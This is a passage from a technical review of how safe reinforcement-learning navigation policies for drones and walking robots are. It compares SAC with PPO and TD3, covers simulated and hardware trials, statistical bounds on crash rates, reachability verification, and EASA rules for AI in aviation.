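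*ScanDreamer* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has a better test design, although it uses a model-based learner instead of SAC. It trained a drone on 24,000 generated scenes and tested it over 1,560 flights in new scenes, grouped by how they differed from the training set. It repeated everything with three seeds. The drone collided on 3.6% of flights, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points between seeds. Without a penalty for flying in directions the camera couldn't see, it collided on 9.9%. Single-seed studies can't show whether a difference of a few points would remain after retraining.

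### Time-outs and clean sensors

A success rate counts a drone that hovers safely until time runs out as a failure, just like one that hits a wall. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, AirDreamer, the older method they compared against, succeeded on 59.6% of flights and collided on 28.8%, so about one flight in nine ended in some other way. Zhang, Gao and colleagues define a collision rate but compare the algorithms by success rate and return. SAC and PPO could have the same success rate but very different safety if SAC crashes and PPO stalls, as PPO did in front of the wall in Obstacle2D.

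A collision doesn't always end the run. In Lee and Moon's simulator, a drone can pass through a pillar, receive the penalty and still land.

Simulated sensors are usually unrealistically accurate. Lee and Moon gave the policy exact positions, as did Deflesselle and colleagues, and Zhang, Gao and colleagues leave sensor noise to future work. But Vaglio and colleagues added random error to every laser reading and replaced 6% of the readings with either zero or the maximum range. A false maximum makes a person disappear from that beam, which is more dangerous than a small error in distance. A policy that passes obstacles with almost no clearance would probably perform worse with either error.

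Neither Ali nor Deflesselle and colleagues say whether the robot sampled its commands from the policy during tests or executed the mean action, so it is unclear which controller they evaluated.

### SAC against PPO and TD3

None of these studies shows that SAC collides less than TD3, and some suggest that it collides more. TD3 was six points ahead in Ali's unseen world, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one training run of each algorithm and one world. Deng and Chen's results are a tie. With eight moving obstacles, SAC succeeded in 264 runs and TD3 in 271, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the forest with 200 pillars, SAC failed on 34 flights and TD3 on 14. That gap is too large to come from chance differences between flights alone, though it could still reflect tuning or the training seed.

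The evidence that SAC outperforms PPO is weaker. SAC failed less often at all three forest densities, but by at most 7 flights in 128, and PPO did better in the ducts.

Other choices seem to matter at least as much as the choice of algorithm. Random obstacle positions raised the success rate of Naeem and Haque's policy by 19 points, and the Lagrangian constraint raised PPO's by 20 points in the densest forest. The repulsive reward term raised SAC's by up to 82 points. Mohammad and Bezzo's SAC-tuned barrier also made a large difference.

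### More pillars, more speed

In the forest results, failures rise with the number of pillars in a way consistent with a roughly constant risk per pillar. SAC's success rate was 86.7% with 100 pillars. If every additional 100 pillars carried the same risk, that rate would fall to 75% with 200 pillars and 65% with 300. The measured rates were 73% and 66%, and PPO and TD3 fit the same rule about as well. A constant risk per pillar would also compound over a longer flight through the same forest. A success rate therefore means little without the density of the scene and the length of the flight.

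Moving obstacles may be worse than that. In Deng and Chen's tests, SAC's failures rose from 10 to 36 in 300 runs when the number of moving obstacles increased from four to eight. The layout also changed, but the obstacles' speed did not, so the result doesn't directly show how SAC handles faster ones.

The only experiment that varies the robot's own speed uses the constrained PPO of Zhang, Gao and colleagues. Its success rate stayed at or above about 94% in most conditions between 2 and 11 m/s, but with 300 pillars it dropped noticeably above 8 m/s. At that speed, a drone whose scanner reaches 4 m has half a second between detecting a pillar and hitting it. The drone in the running example, which brakes at 4 m/s², would need 8 m to stop from 8 m/s. It could stop within the scanner's range only from speeds below about 5.7 m/s. Above that it has to swerve, and in a dense forest another pillar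 may be in its way.

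## Hardware trials, verification and what they can establish

A failure rate measured in simulation is a prediction about the real machine, and only trials on that machine can test it. Researchers have run SAC policies on real legged robots since 2018, and more recently on drones. Few counted failures, and in the clearest drone result, researchers had used other methods to modify the SAC policy before flying it.

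### Learning to walk on the robot itself

In 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues used SAC to train a Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with two motors per leg, without a simulator. The reward encouraged forward speed and penalised pitching too far and extending the front legs under the body, the most common failures that forced a person to reset the robot. This was plain SAC, with safety handled only through the reward. Training took 160,000 steps, or about 400 episodes and two hours. Someone had to put the robot back whenever it fell or drifted too far from its starting point.

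Haarnoja and colleagues don't say how many times the robot fell. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) write in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* that this set-up needed hundreds of human interventions in a single training run, so a person must have stepped in after a large share of the 400 episodes.

The Minitaur's policy was trained only on flat ground, but it also walked up and down a slope, pushed through a pile of wooden blocks and stepped down stairs. Haarnoja and colleagues credit the entropy bonus for this. They don't report how many attempts the robot made, and they didn't test the same obstacles with a policy trained without the bonus. The definition of success also matters, since ramming an obstacle counted as a good result for the Minitaur but would be a crash for a drone.

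Two years later, Ha and colleagues trained the same type of robot with Lagrangian SAC. Their safety signal was the smaller of two margins, 15° minus the body's pitch and 30° minus its roll. The constraint required this signal to be at least zero on average at every time step. Because the constraint limits only an average, it still permits falls. A robot that pitches 5° in nine runs out of ten and lies on its nose at 90° in the tenth has margins of 10° and −75°, which average 1.5°, so it meets the constraint.

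Ha and colleagues trained separate policies for walking forwards and backwards and always practised the one that led back to the middle of the training area. On flat ground, two of three training runs needed no human help, and the third needed two resets after the robot got stuck in a corner. On a soft mattress and on a doormat full of crevices, training needed 20 to 30 resets, which the researchers attribute mostly to the smaller training areas.

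A run without manual resets can still include many falls, because a hand-designed controller stood the robot up after each one. The fall counts come from simulations with five seeds per method, in which Lagrangian SAC fell about 40 times while learning to walk and SAC with no safety term fell more than 100 times. SAC with a fixed penalty weight of 1 fell less often than Lagrangian SAC, but a weight of 100 was too high and hurt task performance.

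This is the most favourable hardware comparison for plain SAC covered here, because a well-chosen penalty weight beat the constraint. But finding that weight requires trying several, and on a real robot every bad guess causes falls. Ha and colleagues argue for the constraint for this reason.

### Two drones in an arena

*Shared Voxel-Map-Based Cooperative Indoor UAV Guidance*, from July 2026, reports testing a SAC policy in simulated corridors and then on two real drones. The policy set each drone's forward speed, turning rate and climb rate, using laser-scanner readings and a map that the drones built together. In simulation, both drones reached their goals in 90.3% of trials, compared with 55% for A* search, a classical path-planning method.

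The simulation-trained policy was less stable on the real drones. The team at City St George's, University of London, attributes this to sensor artefacts, delayed motor response, calibration errors and differences in the surroundings. To improve stability, they flew the drones with a conservative controller based on A* and recorded the observations and the controller's commands. They then fine-tuned the actor to reduce the squared difference between its commands and the recorded ones. The policy flew best early in fine-tuning and tended to get worse with more of it.

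This kind of fine-tuning is imitation learning, which uses no reward, entropy bonus or critic, so the actor used in flight was not trained on SAC's objective alone.

The two drones flew in a 13 m by 8 m arena with wooden panels as obstacles. The team tested five layouts, from an empty arena to a T-shaped wall, with ten trials of each. Both drones completed all 50 trials without a collision, a safety stop or human intervention. With three panels, one drone waited while the other passed through the narrow gap, although nobody had programmed them to take turns.

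Other software also kept the drones apart and away from the panels by checking the distance between drones and restricting movement when the laser scanner detected something close. A trial that ended in a safety stop would have counted as a failure, but one in which the checks only altered the route could still succeed. On the two-panel course, the checks pushed one drone onto a wider path. The 50 trials are therefore good evidence about the whole system, but they don't show how often the SAC policy would have crashed by itself, because the team reports no comparable trials of the policy before fine-tuning or without the checks. The team also reports no hardware results for the A*-based controller, which may have been just as safe.

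### Flights with other learners

*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison with a filter in the loop, though it uses PPO rather than SAC. Its policy set a quadrotor's thrust and tilt from a depth image, and a higher-order barrier filter corrected those commands during flight. The indoor tests comprised 120 flights, ten at each combination of four clutter levels and three target speeds. The reported success rates imply four failures, one at 5 m/s and three at 7 m/s, all in the two most cluttered layouts. The drone also passed an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s on all ten attempts and flew through a forest at an average of 7 m/s.

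Every real flight used the filter, so its contribution can be measured only in simulation. Across 400 simulated flights at each speed, it raised the success rate from 94% to 100% at 5 m/s and from 52% to 75% at 7 m/s. It changed the command on about 13% of control steps. Zhang, Lei and colleagues describe the corrected commands as provably safe, yet a quarter of the simulated flights at 7 m/s failed with the filter on. The proof covers obstacles that the filter knows about and can still avoid, and the filter uses the nearest obstacle point in the depth camera's recent view. In a separate simulated test with dense moving obstacles, 64% of flights succeeded, and most failures involved something approaching from a blind spot.

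Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, trained a policy by following gradients through the simulator, with a Lagrange multiplier on obstacle clearance. They flew about ten of their test cases on a real quadrotor without entering an obstacle. In a continuous circuit of 12 legs among four cylinders, the drone cut 8 cm into a cylinder on one leg. External cameras tracked the drone, and the software gave the policy the positions of virtual cylinders, with real objects only approximately in their places. The flights therefore tested control but not obstacle detection.

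The largest set of trials used a wheeled robot. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained TD3 with a limit on CVaR, the average cost over the worst episodes, and ran the policy 500 times on a Jackal robot in a laboratory laid out like the simulator. The robot collided in 8% of those trials, compared with 1.7% in simulation. With an 8% collision rate, there is a 43% chance of seeing no collisions in ten trials.

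### What a clean record proves

Suppose a drone crashes with probability p on each flight and the flights are independent. The probability of n flights without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a drone completes n independent flights without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on its crash rate is about 3/n, where 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. After 300 such flights, the bound is just under 1%, because a drone with a crash rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of completing them all without a crash. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the flights can't show that.

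Low crash rates therefore take a long time to demonstrate. Demonstrating the 1% chance limit in the running example takes 300 crash-free flights, or 50 minutes in the air at ten seconds each. A limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 flights and more than eight hours. A limit of one crash per million flights would take nearly a year of continuous flying.

Crashes during the test raise the bound. The 3 becomes 4.7 after one crash, 6.3 after two and 9.2 after four. With one crash, meeting the 1% limit therefore takes about 475 flights. The table applies the exact version of this calculation to the trials above.

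| Source | What controlled the robot | Trials | Failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Voxel-Map-Based Cooperative Indoor UAV Guidance* | SAC actor fine-tuned by imitation, with safety checks | 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Zhang, Lei and colleagues, fixed obstacles | PPO with a barrier filter | 120 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Zhang, Lei and colleagues, moving obstacle | PPO with a barrier filter | 10 | 0 | 26% |
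| Tan and colleagues, test cases | constrained policy, no filter | about 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Tan and colleagues, circuit | constrained policy, no filter | 12 legs | 1 | 34% |
| He and colleagues | risk-constrained TD3 | 500 | about 40 | 10% |

None of these trials comes close to establishing a 1% limit on the failure rate. The 50 drone trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in 18. The SAC system's bound is lower than the wheeled robot's, but this doesn't show that it is safer, because the two machines did different tasks in different rooms and one of them had extra safety checks.

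The bounds also assume independent trials, and robot trials often aren't independent. The 50 drone trials repeated five layouts ten times each. If the layout alone decided whether the drones crashed, the ten trials on each layout would count as one, leaving five independent trials and a bound of 45%. The right bound probably lies between that and the bound for 50 independent trials, because take-off, sensor noise and the second drone's position vary from trial to trial. An engineer can avoid this problem by drawing a new layout, start and goal at random for every flight.

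Testing repeatedly until the drone passes is a subtler mistake. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) trains a policy until it meets its constraints on a stored set of scenarios, then tests it on newly sampled ones. If it fails, the failed scenarios join the stored set and training starts again. Using new scenarios is the right choice, since a policy can learn the old ones, but each round gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck. A drone with a true crash rate of 1% passes a 300-flight test about 5% of the time. If ten rounds of retraining leave that rate unchanged, the drone has a 40% chance of passing at least once. To keep the overall chance at 5%, each of the ten rounds would need about 530 flights without a crash. The same problem arises when a team tries several saved versions of a policy on the robot and reports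 the best one.

### When the conditions change

The bound applies only to the rooms, speeds, lighting, batteries and software from which the trials were drawn. If any of these changes, p can change too, and the old trials do not bound its new value.

Tan and colleagues tested their policy in simulation, where it is easy to run many flights. It collided in 0.44% of 10,240 scenarios with four obstacles, which puts the upper bound on the collision rate at about 0.6%. When they tested it with eight obstacles set closer together, the worst 5% of flights went at least 19 cm into an obstacle, so the collision rate was at least 5%. Thousands of flights had given a precise estimate for the first room, but that estimate was roughly ten times too low for the denser one.

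The results also depend on the simulator. In a second simulator with more realistic dynamics and its own low-level controller, the same policy's average deepest intrusion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 mm to 19 mm, and the worst was nearly 10 cm.

Part of a test can still be useful. If 30 of the drone's 300 clean flights took place with a fan blowing, a customer who always flies in a draught can rely on those 30, which give a bound of about 10%. This works only for conditions that the testers thought to include.

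Hardware changes as well. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a 192 g quadrotor learned to fly fast along a fixed path. When the researchers then added a 60 g payload or clipped its propellers, its tracking errors immediately became large. Their system retrains the policy on a separate computer while the drone is flying, at about nine seconds per update, and a single update to its model of the drone cut the errors sharply. The system also raised the drone's top speed from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s in about 100 seconds of flight. But the count of trials has to start again after each policy update, because the earlier flights tested a different policy. Ren and colleagues tested without obstacles and set a limit on tracking error, so their results are a different kind of evidence from a collision count.

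### Checking the network without flying it

An engineer can calculate which commands a trained network could give by analysing the network itself instead of sampling flights. *Reachability analysis* does this for a whole set of inputs at once. Its result, the reachable set, contains every output the network can produce from those inputs.

He et al. applied it to their wheeled robot. The policy observed 20 laser distances, the distance and direction to the goal, its previous commands and its remaining cost budget, and it set the robot's forward and turning speeds. For each observation the robot had recorded, they computed the range of commands the policy could give if every input were off by up to 0.01 in either direction.

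The calculation passes this uncertainty through the network one layer at a time. This is easy for a single neuron. If a command equals tanh(2x) and x lies between 0.49 and 0.51, the command lies between 0.753 and 0.770. A network is harder because one input error reaches the output by many routes. If one neuron outputs x and another outputs 1 − x, their sum is always exactly 1, but adding their separate ranges gives 0.98 to 1.02. Over many neurons, this excess can make the final range too wide to be useful. POLAR, the tool He and colleagues used, therefore represents each neuron's output as a polynomial in the input errors, plus an interval that covers whatever the polynomial misses. This lets the calculation account for errors that cancel. The final range may still be too wide, but it always includes every possible command.

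He and colleagues then checked for collisions. For each of the two commands, they took the lowest, middle and highest value in the range, which makes nine combinations. They simulated the robot's motion under each combination for one control interval and called the state safe if the robot stayed more than 40 cm from every obstacle in all nine. The *safety rate*, the share of recorded states that pass, was 99.1% for their policy in simulation. The check took about 2.5 seconds per state, which is far too slow to run while driving.

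The guarantee covers only the range of commands, and only for the recorded states and input errors of at most 0.01. If a laser beam misses a person and returns its maximum range, the error is far larger than that. The collision check tests nine of infinitely many commands, and He and colleagues state that it doesn't prove the robot's continued motion is safe.

The check also covers only one step ahead. In the earlier example, a drone 1 m from a wall at 3 m/s cannot stop in time, but it moves only 3 cm in the next hundredth of a second and touches nothing. A check of this type would therefore pass that state as safe. This is probably why 94.4% of the states counted as safe in the simulated runs where He and colleagues' policy collided.

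The safety rate also predicts collisions poorly in other comparisons. Ordinary TD3 had a higher safety rate than one of the constrained baselines (98.4% against 97.4%) but collided in more runs (15% against 4%). When He and colleagues moved their own policy to the real robot, its safety rate went from 99.1% to 99.2% while its collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8%. The safety check probably doesn't measure whatever caused the extra collisions, though they present the steady safety rate as evidence that the policy kept its margins.

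*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls this kind of analysis step-wise verification, because it checks only whether the policy picks an unsafe action in a given state, not what happens next. It is the most mature branch of the field, since standard tools for neural networks can do it without a model of the environment. In the worst case, the computing time of exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. Verifying the robot's behavior over a whole journey would also require a model of its motion, its sensors and everything that moves around it.

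Published checks of this kind on SAC-trained policies are hard to find. The comparison by He and colleagues includes methods labelled SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC, but they rebuilt both on TD3 to give all the methods one design. In principle, the analysis suits SAC's mean action, since tanh(μ) is a fixed function of the observation. If the policy keeps sampling, however, its Gaussian gives every command some probability, so the reachable set is the entire command range and no state near the pillar could pass. An engineer would have to turn off the noise or truncate its distribution.

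Network size is another obstacle. He et al. used hidden layers of 26 units to keep the calculation manageable, and they name this as a limitation. The SAC policy on the Minitaur had two hidden layers of 256 units each.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Anyone who wants to fly a learned policy commercially will eventually have to convince a regulator. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) set out its approach in September in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. Its principle is that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. EASA wants evidence that a system performs its function reliably within a declared *operational domain*, the range of conditions the applicant says it is meant for. The evidence should cover normal, abnormal and edge cases and feed into the aircraft's overall safety assessment. Monitoring continues after approval to catch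 changes in the data and drops in performance.

Regulators deal with changed conditions by requiring the applicant to declare the domain in which a claim holds. A claim based on 300 clean flights in a lit room holds only in lit rooms, so the applicant has to state that limit in writing and have some way to keep the drone out of dark rooms.

EASA classifies AI systems by how much people remain involved, from level 0, where AI only processes information, to level 3, where it may act with little or no human intervention in real time. A drone that steers itself around pillars would probably be level 2 if a pilot supervises it and level 3 if not.

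There are no finished European rules for SAC policies yet. EASA's March 2024 guidance covers machine learning at levels 1 and 2. A proposed successor, released on 3 June 2026 for ten weeks of comments, adds reinforcement learning and explores level 3. In a separate formal rulemaking process, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), that proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and is aimed at levels 1 and 2, with a second proposal for particular areas of aviation planned for 2026. EASA's terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, start from the 2024 guidance, which predates the material on reinforcement learning.

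EASA asks how the applicant selected and labelled the training data and whether the data are representative. These questions fit SAC awkwardly because it does not train on a fixed, labelled data set. The policy generates its own experience and visits dangerous states less often as it improves. The nearest equivalent would be evidence about the simulator, the reward and the starting conditions, and a record of how often training reached the states that matter for safety.

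Run-time assurance avoids some of these difficulties by not relying on the network. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, describes this arrangement for aircraft. A simple monitor, built and tested by conventional methods, watches the complex function and hands control to a trusted backup before the aircraft leaves its safe limits. The barrier filters in earlier sections work on a related principle, but they adjust the command instead of switching controllers.

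For the example drone, the backup could be full braking. At 3 m/s it needs 1.125 m to stop, and if the monitor and motors together take 0.1 s to react, it travels another 0.3 m before it starts to brake. The monitor must trigger braking at least 1.43 m from the wall, plus whatever margin the designer wants. An engineer can measure the braking, the delay and the sensor error on a test bench without knowing how SAC trained the policy, and those measurements still hold if the policy later changes.

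The monitor depends on its sensors. In the London arena, laser returns from the two drones' own bodies and from reflections appeared on the map as obstacles that weren't there, and the team had to filter them out for both the policy and the safety checks. Such false obstacles make a monitor stop the drone unnecessarily. If the policy and the monitor use the same scanner, neither can detect a real pillar that the scanner misses.
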